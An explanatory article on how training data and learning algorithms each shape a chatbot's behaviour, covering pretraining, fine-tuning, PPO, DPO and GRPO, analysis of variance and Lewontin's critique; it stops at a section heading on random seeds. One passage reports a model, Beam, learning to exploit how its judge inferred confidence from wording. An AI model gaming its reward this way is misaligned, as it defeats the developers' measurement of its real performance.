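# Training data and learning algorithms: which shapes a deployed chatbot's behaviour more?

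## How a chatbot gets its behaviour, and what counts as data or as algorithm

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language using a large language model. The model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed set of calculations that uses them. Given some text, it calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The chatbot's tone, opinions and refusals come from training, not from anyone writing them into the weights by hand. In training, a procedure adjusts the weights over many steps in response to text, example answers and judgements about answers.

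A model's training data is everything it learns from, and its learning algorithm is the procedure that turns that data into a model. How much each shapes a chatbot matters to anyone who wants to change its behaviour, because replacing the examples and changing the procedure are different jobs. Developers sometimes do both. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), engineers working on the company's language model, Beam, used filters and also altered the scores that steered training because they wanted fewer template-like answers and less needless formatting.

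Specialists give different answers about whether data or algorithms have more influence. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) writes that "data usually dominates small algorithmic differences". In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same preference data with different algorithms and found that the models took different stances on political topics. They can both be right, because Lambert is mainly concerned with how well models perform, and Bhatia and colleagues with the opinions models express. Any comparison of data and algorithms therefore has to define "larger influence" first.

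### Pretraining

The first and longest stage takes in text, in enormous amounts. For Beam it was 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific documents, after the company had filtered them and removed duplicates. The weights start out random. At each position in a text the model outputs its probabilities, and the procedure looks up how much probability fell on the token that really came next. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the phrase "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model gives "sugar" a high probability. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed here over the positions $t$ of a text:

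$$L_{\text{pretraining}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities a model with those weights assigns. If "sugar" had a probability of one half, the loss at that position would be about 0.7, and if it had a probability of one in a hundred, the loss would be 4.6. The optimizer, a rule for converting losses into weight changes, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this for each batch of text.

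This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert notes that if given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany. Many developers then train the model further on more carefully chosen material, a phase they call midtraining. Reflection AI used midtraining to increase the length of text that Beam can handle to a million tokens.

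One question in the study by Bhatia and colleagues is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The loss does not refer to immigration, but the corpus contains many sentences about it, and the model will tend to follow such a question with whatever tends to follow it in the corpus. The model could therefore pick up a stance from the balance of the texts. The filters could also contribute, because a rule meant to keep well-written pages may keep more of one side's pages than the other's. Bhatia and colleagues began their measurements at the base model and left the share of pretraining to later work, so their results do not show how much of a stance enters in this way.

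### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training, which covers everything from here on, usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its input is a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$, each with an example answer $y$ for the model to imitate. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. Written out token by token, this is the pretraining loss again. The developer merely masks the prompt, so that the model gets no training in predicting what users type. Lambert lists a few other adjustments, such as smaller batches and a learning rate (the size of each step) ten to a hundred times lower. The change from a text-continuer to an assistant is about the most visible change in the whole process, and it takes place under a nearly unchanged algorithm. The new ingredient is the text.

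Beam has two parent models, one trained for coding and similar tasks and one for conduct towards users. In the second model's SFT data, about 58% of the examples were technical ones shared with the first. Conversations with users made up 15% and requests that test safety 1.6%. Examples in which the model states what it is and who made it were 0.5% of the examples and 0.01% of the tokens. Much of this data was machine-generated. For the conversations, Reflection AI took real users' opening prompts from a public collection called WildChat and had a model play the user for up to 32 turns.

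Fine-tuning can give a model a stance on immigration without anyone intending it. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on two public datasets normally used to teach models to follow instructions. One was WildChat, this time with the answers an earlier chatbot had given, and the other was Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and solutions. At intervals during training, they drew five answers to each of 50 questions about immigration and had another model, GPT-4o, classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. In a small Llama 3 model, training on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rise was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca did not change the probability of a neutral answer but raised that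 of a supportive one by 0.15. These results match the leanings of the datasets. Of the passages related to the study's topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

### Preference optimization and reinforcement learning

During imitation, the model only sees answers to copy, so it never learns that one answer is worse than another. The remaining stages supply comparisons. In preference optimization, the data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$, where a person or another model has marked $y^{+}$ as better. Three methods recur in the research on this subject.

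The oldest of them for chatbots is proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a reward model. The developer first trains the reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and an answer. Its loss is $-\log \sigma\left(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\right)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss falls as the better answer's score rises above the other's. After that the pairs have done their work. The chatbot model generates new answers of its own (rollouts), the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the weights so as to increase

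$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score. To raise it, PPO compares the score with another network's prediction. It makes tokens more likely when the score was higher than predicted and less likely when it was lower. To keep each step small, PPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved a set proportion from its earlier value.

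The second term is the KL penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers need some such limit because the reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and training a model to maximise its scores without restraint produces answers that score well but read badly. As a side effect, the penalty keeps the model's stance on a topic such as immigration close to whatever it learned in SFT. When Bhatia and colleagues varied $\beta$ under PPO, stances hardly moved at a large value and shifted further at a smaller one. The choice of $\beta$, which is part of the algorithm, therefore helps determine how much of the earlier data's influence survives. Lambert reports that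 many recipes for training models to reason have dropped the penalty altogether, which is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to zero.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and without rollouts. Its inventors started from the exact solution of the PPO objective above and derived a loss that a developer can apply straight to the file of pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

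Each fraction compares an answer's current probability with its probability under the reference model. The loss depends only on how the two fractions compare, and it falls when the better answer's fraction rises relative to the worse one's. Lambert observes that in practice both probabilities often drop, but the worse answer's drops further.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) returns to rollouts but drops PPO's extra network. The model generates a group of answers to the same prompt, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the method grades on a curve:

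$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and $A_i$, the advantage, determines how strongly training makes answer $i$ more or less likely. If one answer of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the rest about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers in controlled proportions. They suggest that ties in reward are one reason GRPO and DPO respond differently to the same mixture of opinions. Once a model nearly always picks the same option, the rewards within a group hardly differ and GRPO's signal weakens, whereas DPO keeps training on its fixed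 pairs.

These stages could affect how a chatbot answers the immigration question if raters favoured one side outright, or if they favoured warmer or fuller answers that happened to lean one way. Bhatia and colleagues found little of either in two popular preference datasets. The preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in style, so they give any of the methods little information about which stance to favour.

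PPO and GRPO are both forms of reinforcement learning (RL), which is now done at large scale. Beam's RL training took four weeks and more than 100 million rollouts. The reward can come from a model of human preferences, a program that checks a calculation, or a judge, which is a language model that grades answers against written criteria. In one set of tasks, meant to teach Beam to admit ignorance, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an admission of not knowing 0.5. Guessing raises the expected reward only if the guess is more likely right than wrong, so the 0.5 sets how confident the model should be before it answers.

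The scale alone would have achieved little, however, since the model at first almost never admitted ignorance, and RL can only reward what turns up in the rollouts. Reflection AI therefore seeded the behaviour beforehand, with SFT examples of which two thirds were admissions. The company's engineers put the general point into an equation. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of the rollouts, and $L$ is the logarithm of its odds $p/(1-p)$, then during GRPO

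$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p\,(1-p)$$

where $g$ says how many standard deviations the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives in the same group, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour with positive $g$ spreads, one with negative $g$ dies out, and one that scores no differently from the rest stays at the level SFT left it. A companion equation for the reward itself, with the constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a simpler predictor. That is a developer's result on its own recipe, and the correlation concerns rewards; for unwanted behaviours the engineers report only that the equation foretold whether they would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Still, the form of the equation is instructive. The starting share $p$ comes from earlier data, $g$ from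 the reward signal and $\kappa\eta$ from the settings of the algorithm, and the three are multiplied together. If the model never opposes immigration in its rollouts, a judge that likes such answers has nothing to amplify.

### What deployment adds

After training, the weights no longer change, but the chatbot's behaviour can still change a good deal. The operator usually begins every conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user does not write and often cannot read. Lambert says it typically includes the date and time, and fixes for unwanted behaviour. A single sentence in it can make a chatbot talk like a pirate, and deleting that sentence stops it. Many products also insert notes saved from earlier conversations and pages retrieved from the web. The model receives all of this as text to continue from. When a user asks about immigration, for example, the operator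 may have instructed the model to stay neutral, the saved notes may include the user's own politics, and a retrieved article may supply the arguments.

None of it is training data in the sense used here, because it doesn't change the weights. But it makes the causes of behaviour harder to identify, since a tester who sees only the chatbot's replies cannot tell whether a stance comes from the weights or from a hidden prompt. Developers sometimes put the same trait in both. When Reflection AI trained Beam to identify itself, half of the SFT examples used the company's own system prompt and half used a generic one, to fix the identity in the weights.

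### Sorting the ingredients

Text corpora and example answers are clearly data. The architecture (the layout of the network), the loss, the optimizer and their settings, such as the learning rate and $\beta$, are clearly part of the algorithm. Three other ingredients are harder to classify.

A reward model is part of the algorithm and takes the place of a scoring rule that a programmer might have written, but it learns how to score from ratings. If different people supply the ratings, the algorithm rewards different answers, even though the code is the same. A judge with written criteria is also hard to classify as data or algorithm. Reflection AI at first graded factual answers on five levels, with more credit for a confident correct answer than for a hedged one, and the model learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording. The engineers cut the scale to three levels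 and rewrote the judge's instructions. One could call that a change to the reward function, and so to the algorithm, or a change to the feedback the model learned from.

On-policy data, meaning examples that the current version of the model generates during training, are hard to classify for a different reason. The weights change in response to them, as with other examples, but nobody collected them. Each update also changes the model that produces the next batch, so a different learning rate or reward would have led to different examples. PPO and GRPO train on such data, while standard DPO uses a dataset that exists before training starts. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, falls in between because its developers built preference pairs in advance but included answers from the model they were about to tune.

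Training examples can also come from a teacher model, whose answers are used to train a student model. The answers in WildChat, for example, come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Bhatia and colleagues think GPT-3.5's habit of cautious, refusal-like replies probably explains why students trained on WildChat turn neutral on immigration. In their experiment, this rightly counts as an effect of the dataset, but it is also partly an effect of how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. Reading the examples will not always reveal a teacher's influence. Liu and colleagues found that students took on their teachers' leanings from task examples that contained no explicit opinion questions.

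Distillation makes data and algorithm even harder to separate. According to *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026), SFT on a teacher's answers amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's. A newer technique, on-policy distillation, minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, using answers that the student generates and the teacher's probabilities for every token. Solar Open 2, another recent language model, was trained this way from twelve specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this divergence as the entire objective. Beam's two parents were also merged by on-policy distillation. The same teacher can thus be data under SFT, where it supplies a file of text, and part of the algorithm under on-policy distillation, where it supplies a term in the loss. The teacher's origin also matters,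 because an external teacher brings in the data and algorithms of whoever built it. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) distinguishes external teachers from those that a developer has trained by RL from the student's own base model.

Researchers draw the line between data and algorithm to suit their experiments. Bhatia and colleagues count the reward model as part of the PPO algorithm, which they compare with DPO on the same preference datasets. Liu and colleagues compare the effect of the mixture of opinions in the corpus with that of the sequence of methods, so the answers that a model generates under GRPO count as part of the method. Someone who counted those answers as data would attribute some of the same results to data instead. The comparisons below therefore include what changed (a corpus, a reward model, a teacher or the value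 of $\beta$) and whether the researchers counted it as data or as algorithm.

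## What it means to say that one influence is larger

Suppose a developer trains four chatbots, one for each combination of two datasets and two algorithms, and then counts how many of their answers to questions about immigration are supportive. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Dataset B | 60% | 70% | 65% |
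| Average | 40% | 50% | 45% |

Changing the dataset adds 40 percentage points under either algorithm, and changing the algorithm adds 10 points on either dataset. Researchers often summarise a table like this as shares of variance, which measure how much of the spread in the results goes with each factor. The overall average is 45%. Both dataset averages lie 20 points from it, so the squared distance is 400 for each of the four chatbots and 1,600 in total. Both algorithm averages lie 5 points from it, which gives 4 × 25 = 100. Together these make 1,700, which is also the sum of the four results' squared distances from 45. Data therefore accounts for 1,600/1,700 of the variance, or about 94%, and the algorithm accounts for the other 6%. The contrast is starker than in percentage points because squaring gives an effect four times as large a share sixteen times as large.

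Now the developer swaps dataset B for dataset C, which is much more like A:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Dataset C | 24% | 34% | 29% |
| Average | 22% | 32% | 27% |

The dataset averages are now only 2 points from the overall average, so data contributes 16 to the sum of squares, while the algorithm still contributes 100. Data's share has fallen to about 14% and the algorithm's has risen to about 86%, although switching algorithms has the same effect as before. Two teams could run these two experiments and publish opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. A share of variance holds only for the range of options compared, and researchers choose that range, so picking two corpora that differ sharply will make data look more influential.

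The share also depends on which behaviour the developer measures. If the developer had counted words instead of supportive answers, the same four chatbots might have differed mainly by algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues examined preference datasets whose pairs differ mainly in style. Replacing one of these datasets could change a chatbot's tone a good deal but hardly affect its politics.

### Interaction

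In both tables the effects simply add up. They need not:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset D | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Dataset E | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Every average is 30%, so neither the data nor the algorithm explains any of the variance on its own. Yet changing either one while keeping the other moves the result by 20 points. All of the variance is interaction, the part of an outcome that depends on the combination. This could happen if algorithm 1 imitated every answer in a dataset and algorithm 2 favoured the answers that raters liked best. If most answers in D opposed immigration but the best-rated ones supported it, and E had the reverse pattern, switching from algorithm 1 to algorithm 2 would make the chatbot more supportive with D and less supportive with E.

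A developer who used only dataset D would conclude that algorithm 2 makes chatbots more supportive, and one who used only E would conclude the opposite. To detect this interaction, a developer needs a crossed experiment, which tests every combination of algorithm and dataset. Researchers have run several crossed experiments, some combining training recipes with corpora and others combining base models with fine-tuning datasets. The developer also has to repeat each combination with different random seeds, because with only one run of each, chance differences look the same as an interaction.

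### Lewontin's argument

Biologists earlier had a similar argument about genes and environment. Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait that is genetic. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) recounts how the psychologist Arthur Jensen inferred from the high heritability of IQ among white people that genes largely caused the difference in average IQ between white and black Americans. The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied in 1970 with an example of two plant populations, each so inbred that its members are genetically identical, but with different genes in each population. Heritability within each population is zero, yet the difference between the two can be entirely genetic. Conversely, the variation within each population can be entirely genetic while the difference between them is entirely environmental.

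Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006) made the objection general. If two men build a wall by laying bricks side by side, one can count each man's bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks tells us nothing about who contributed more. Geneticists avoided this problem by asking about differences from the average instead:

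$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e$$

Here $Y$ is an individual's measurement and $\mu$ is the population average. $G$ is the average of everyone with the same genes, $E$ is the average of everyone in the same environment, $GE$ is the interaction, and $e$ is whatever is left over, such as measurement error. The three tables are based on the same calculation, with datasets in place of genes and algorithms in place of environments.

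Lewontin objected that the analysis of variance doesn't measure what people want to know. Its results are local, because the genetic and environmental effects, $G$ and $E$, are averages over whichever genes and environments happen to be common. The shares of variance also don't show how much variation would disappear if one factor stopped varying. Suppose two algorithms both give 30% supportive answers on one dataset, but give 10% and 50% on another. The variance across the four resulting chatbots is 200. If every developer then adopted the second dataset, the variance would double to 400, even though one source of variation had gone. Heritability is also a poor guide to whether a trait can be treated. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely after a simple change of environment, as treatable inherited disorders of metabolism show.

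Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, meaning the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. In one set of real measurements of how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures, the better of two chromosomes at one temperature was often the worse at another. Lewontin accepted that the analysis of variance does estimate something about causes in one case, where the effects of genes and environment add up, as in the first two tables above. But a small interaction within a narrow range of conditions is weak evidence that the effects add up over a wide range.

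The paper concludes that the simple analysis of variance "has no use at all". In *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* (2006), the sociologist Jeremy Freese accepted most of the argument but not that conclusion. He held that an estimate about one population is meaningful, and can be useful, to people who remember that it is about one population. The same seems true for chatbots. A developer choosing between datasets A and B and between algorithms 1 and 2 can take the 94% as a good reason to think harder about the dataset. The full table would be more useful, and it is easier to get for language models than for people, since anyone with enough computing power can train on the same dataset with several algorithms, while nobody, as Lewontin noted, can raise the same human genotype in several environments. A share of variance may still be the best estimate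 available for released chatbots, because their makers will not retrain them for an outsider's experiment.

The disagreement in biology has never been fully resolved. Shen and Feldman think Lewontin's critique still holds, while the philosopher Neven Sesardic argued against it in *Heritability and Causality*. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggested that Lewontin and Sesardic had different concepts of causation in mind and different reasons for asking.

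### The dispute in machine learning

A similar dispute arose in machine learning in June 2020 over PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. Someone gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama and it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE had learned from a collection of mostly white faces, and LeCun predicted that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

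The online magazine The Gradient collected the messages that followed. LeCun denied meaning that data was the only cause, and listed feature design, architecture, the objective and the way people deploy a system as other causes. LeCun maintained that data was still the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks now learn their own features from raw inputs. Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, imagined training on the whole American population. With a loss that aims at the average, almost everyone would come out white, whereas with one that aims at the median, more people might come out black. Neither researcher presented an experiment to support the prediction. The two predictions do not conflict, because LeCun held the algorithm fixed and changed the data, which is a move down a column of the first table, while El Mhamdi held the data fixed and moved along a row. When LeCun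 recommended showing the network each category of example equally often, one sceptic replied that this is also an algorithmic choice.

Some of the disagreement was about what "algorithm" means. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, points out that people who think of an algorithm as pure mathematics find it absurd to call one biased. By contrast, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019 used "algorithmic" for entire decision systems, such as police use of face recognition, which can obviously be biased. Stinson prefers a meaning in between, a set of rules for a particular task, and argues that algorithms in this sense can also be biased.

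In *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021), Sara Hooker argued against the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset. Hooker wrote that a trained model can amplify the biases in its data unless developers intervene, and that some designs amplify them more than others.

James Betker made the boldest case for training data in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), a short post written after almost a year of training models at OpenAI. Betker had noticed that models trained on the same dataset ended up behaving the same way, provided they had enough weights and training time. Even image generators with quite different architectures produced the same images. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that names like ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

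There is good evidence of the convergence in image generators. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared seven models that turn random noise into pictures, all trained on the same standard collection of small photographs. Starting from the same noise, models with different architectures and losses produced very similar pictures. Something similar should happen in pretraining, because the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the corpus. Any two algorithms that get close to the minimum should therefore behave alike on text resembling the corpus.

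Betker's "nothing else" goes too far. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) stress that a neural network's loss can have many minima, and argue that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution training finds as well as how fast it gets there. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports a case from financial forecasting in which optimizers reached statistically indistinguishable errors on test data but had learned different functions. Financial data carry little signal, which gives the optimizer a lot of influence over the function learned, so the effect may well be weaker for text. A more serious problem for Betker's claim is that reinforcement learning aims for a higher reward, not a match with a dataset. Betker's reasoning applies best to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where the goal is imitation.

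Colin Raffel, in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (2025), doubts that the work can be divided this way. Raffel describes one camp that treats the data as fixed and improves architectures and training methods, and another that would happily use a standard architecture and improve the pretraining data. The other three work on post-training, engineering for larger scale, and what goes into the prompt. In Raffel's caricature, each camp thinks its own work matters most. The division is convenient for companies with semi-separate teams, but many of the questions Raffel finds interesting cross it. For example, Raffel asks whether some optimizers are more robust to noise in the pretraining data, and whether the people who filter that data should consider which behaviours post-training will try to bring out. Both questions are about how data and training methods interact. Raffel was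 writing about making models more capable, but the second question applies equally to their opinions and manners.

### Three different questions

Whether data or algorithms matter more can depend on whether we are asking what explains the differences among existing chatbots, what a developer can change most cheaply, or what caused a particular behaviour.

Shares of variance suit the question about existing chatbots because these form a definite population, but we can infer little from them about what would happen outside that population. If every company trained on nearly the same web pages, data would explain few of the differences among their products, just as genes explain none of the differences among inbred plants, yet a new corpus might still change all the products. It is also hard to separate the effects of influences that occur together. Lewontin imagined genes that affect skin colour,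 which leads employers to discriminate, which lowers incomes. In a heritability calculation, the resulting differences in "economic success" would be attributed to the genes. Companies likewise choose their data and algorithms together, so a comparison of finished chatbots may attribute the effects of one to the other.

A factor that accounts for less of the variance can still be the better one to change if changing it takes less money or work. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, gives an invented table of plant heights in which fertilizer accounts for about 97% of the variance and breed for 3%. If a farmer can afford either to give slightly more of the plants the expensive fertilizer, which adds 3 units to the average height, or to plant the best breed everywhere, which adds 5, the farmer should choose the breed. For a chatbot developer, changing $\beta$, the weight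 of the KL penalty, means editing one number and repeating a late stage of training, while replacing the pretraining corpus means repeating the longest stage. Hooker argued for looking at model design partly because rebalancing a dataset requires developers to know in advance which sensitive features cause the bias, and to have labels for those features and for everything that could stand in for them. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later paper on AI ethics, adds that developers rarely meet these conditions.

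Sometimes the data cannot be changed. Stinson describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020 and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The ordering rule, the distribution of surnames and the shortage together caused the harm, but the boards could change the rule and hardly the surnames.

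Lewontin held that nobody can divide a single outcome, such as a particular behaviour, between causes that interact. Northcott thinks one can, provided that one names an alternative to each cause. He defines a cause's strength as the outcome with it minus the outcome with the alternative, everything else being equal. The chatbot in the first table that learned from dataset B under algorithm 2 gives 70% supportive answers. Using dataset B instead of dataset A added 40 points, and using algorithm 2 instead of algorithm 1 added 10. Stinson would add that finding the cause does not settle who is to blame, since a dataset can be biased even if the people who gathered it were careful.

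Contributions measured this way do not always add up to the effect of changing both the dataset and the algorithm. In the table of pure interaction, the chatbot with dataset D and algorithm 2 gives 40% supportive answers. Replacing its dataset with E would lower that by 20 points, and so would replacing its algorithm. Replacing both would leave it at 40%.

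## Pretraining experiments that vary the corpus, the architecture and the random seed

To test every combination of corpus and algorithm in pretraining, researchers must train a new model from random weights for each one. This is expensive, so they use models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots and give them tasks that a small text predictor can manage, such as picking the right answer from a short list.

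### Corpora and model recipes from 2019 to 2025

An experiment from 2026 comes closest to comparing data and algorithms directly. The experimenters chose one public corpus and one openly published model recipe (architecture, optimizer, starting weights and learning-rate schedule) for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained a model on every combination of recipe and corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers searched much larger web crawls for pages likely to improve a model.

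They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use loss, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own corpus. They then converted the scores into amounts of computation. The 2025 corpus brought a 12.0-fold gain over the 2019 corpus, meaning that a model trained on it needed only a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score. The newer model recipe brought a 3.7-fold gain.

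The effects of the recipe and the corpus were close to additive. Their sum accounts for 88% of the variance in test scores across the full grid of 49 combinations. The other 12% is a mixture of interaction and chance, which can't be separated because the full grid has only one run per combination. The gains overlap more when measured in computation. Replacing both the corpus and the recipe raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. Apparently a better recipe provides some of the same improvements as a better corpus.

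The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on The Pile, one of the later corpora, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because much of The Pile consists of scientific papers, program code, legal opinions and patents, which are little help with questions in everyday English. The models trained on The Pile might well do better on a programming test.

The small size of the models is a more serious limitation. Small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so the experimenters suspect that careful selection of text matters less in large ones. They also point out that much research on architectures and optimizers aimed to keep training stable as models grew and runs spread over huge numbers of chips. An experiment with small models cannot detect that benefit, so the 3.7 figure probably understates the contribution of model research, since nobody could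 have trained the large models without it.

The ranking of corpora seems to hold over some increase in model size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion weights) and three random seeds. They adjusted the training recipe only for model size. In about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that gave better scores at 150 million weights also did so at 1 billion. Chance probably explains some of the exceptions, because even among the largest models, the standard deviation in accuracy across seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora.

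The benefit of a larger model depends on the corpus, however. In *Efficiency in Language Model Pre-training*, Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues (2026) trained models of 20, 60 and 180 million weights on three corpora. The larger models did consistently better on a mixture of English from many sources, but extra size helped little on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. The corpus had more effect than model size, and a small model trained on the mixed corpus sometimes beat a larger one trained on a narrower corpus. The contrast is partly due to the choice of children's stories as one of the corpora.

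### One corpus, several architectures

The 2026 grid treats each year's model recipe as a package. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed the ingredients separately and compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text, $L_x$, and the loss on the correct answers to test questions, $L_y$. Both fall as training goes on, and the checkpoints of one kind of model trace out a curve:

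$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that this kind of model can reach, while $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve. More training moves a model along its curve. Two models on different curves can predict general text equally well but perform differently on the test questions.

Changing the corpus shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, shifted it slightly, and the number of weights, the learning rate and its schedule made almost no difference. Even replacing Llama with Mamba had little effect, although the two work quite differently. Llama is a transformer, the architecture of most chatbots, in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Mamba reads the text in order and carries forward a running summary. The table gives average losses on test questions for models with about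 420 million weights that had read about 8 billion tokens:

| Corpus | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 |

The corpus accounts for about 98% of the variance in these six figures. The architectures differed more on some individual tests. For example, when both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba had a loss of 5.27 on a set of easy science questions, while Llama had a loss of 5.73.

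These curves don't show how quickly a model learns. A better architecture may move a model down the same curve with less computation, which is the kind of gain the 2026 grid measured. The two results are consistent if the model recipe mainly affects how quickly a model learns from a corpus, and the corpus mainly affects what it learns.

This evidence has gaps. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not train every combination, so they used published models for some, and not all of these fit the expected curve. They also excluded runs with the Adam optimizer because most failed to converge. All their settings are close to current practice, and they cite other researchers who did change how loss translates into test accuracy, by adding layers to the model during training. A more unusual optimizer, of the kind that interests Pascanu and colleagues, might have a similar effect.

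Architecture also makes little difference to the order in which a model learns. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six models each of Pythia (a transformer), Mamba, and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). For each seed, they trained one model of each architecture on the same passages of OpenWebText at the same steps. At intervals, they recorded the probabilities the models gave to words in a large set of ordinary sentences.

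All the models went through the same phases. At first, their probabilities mostly followed each word's overall frequency, whatever the context. Then they came to depend more on the preceding words, in longer and longer sequences, and less on frequency. Finally, this balance stabilised. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the models' probabilities correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures.

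Michaelov and colleagues saw the same phases in models trained on a different corpus, the Pile, so the shared text is probably not the explanation. They think the main cause may be the task of predicting the next word. That task is the loss function, so it is part of the algorithm. Comparisons of architectures cannot reveal its influence because every model has the same task. The corpus supplies the content of each phase by determining which words are common and which words follow which.

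The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with 130 and 169 million weights, and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity of meaning together explained up to 98% of the variance in a model's probabilities early in training, but much less later, especially in the largest Pythia models. The unexplained variance probably includes much of what makes a large model useful, and architectures could still differ in that part.

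### What the random seed changes
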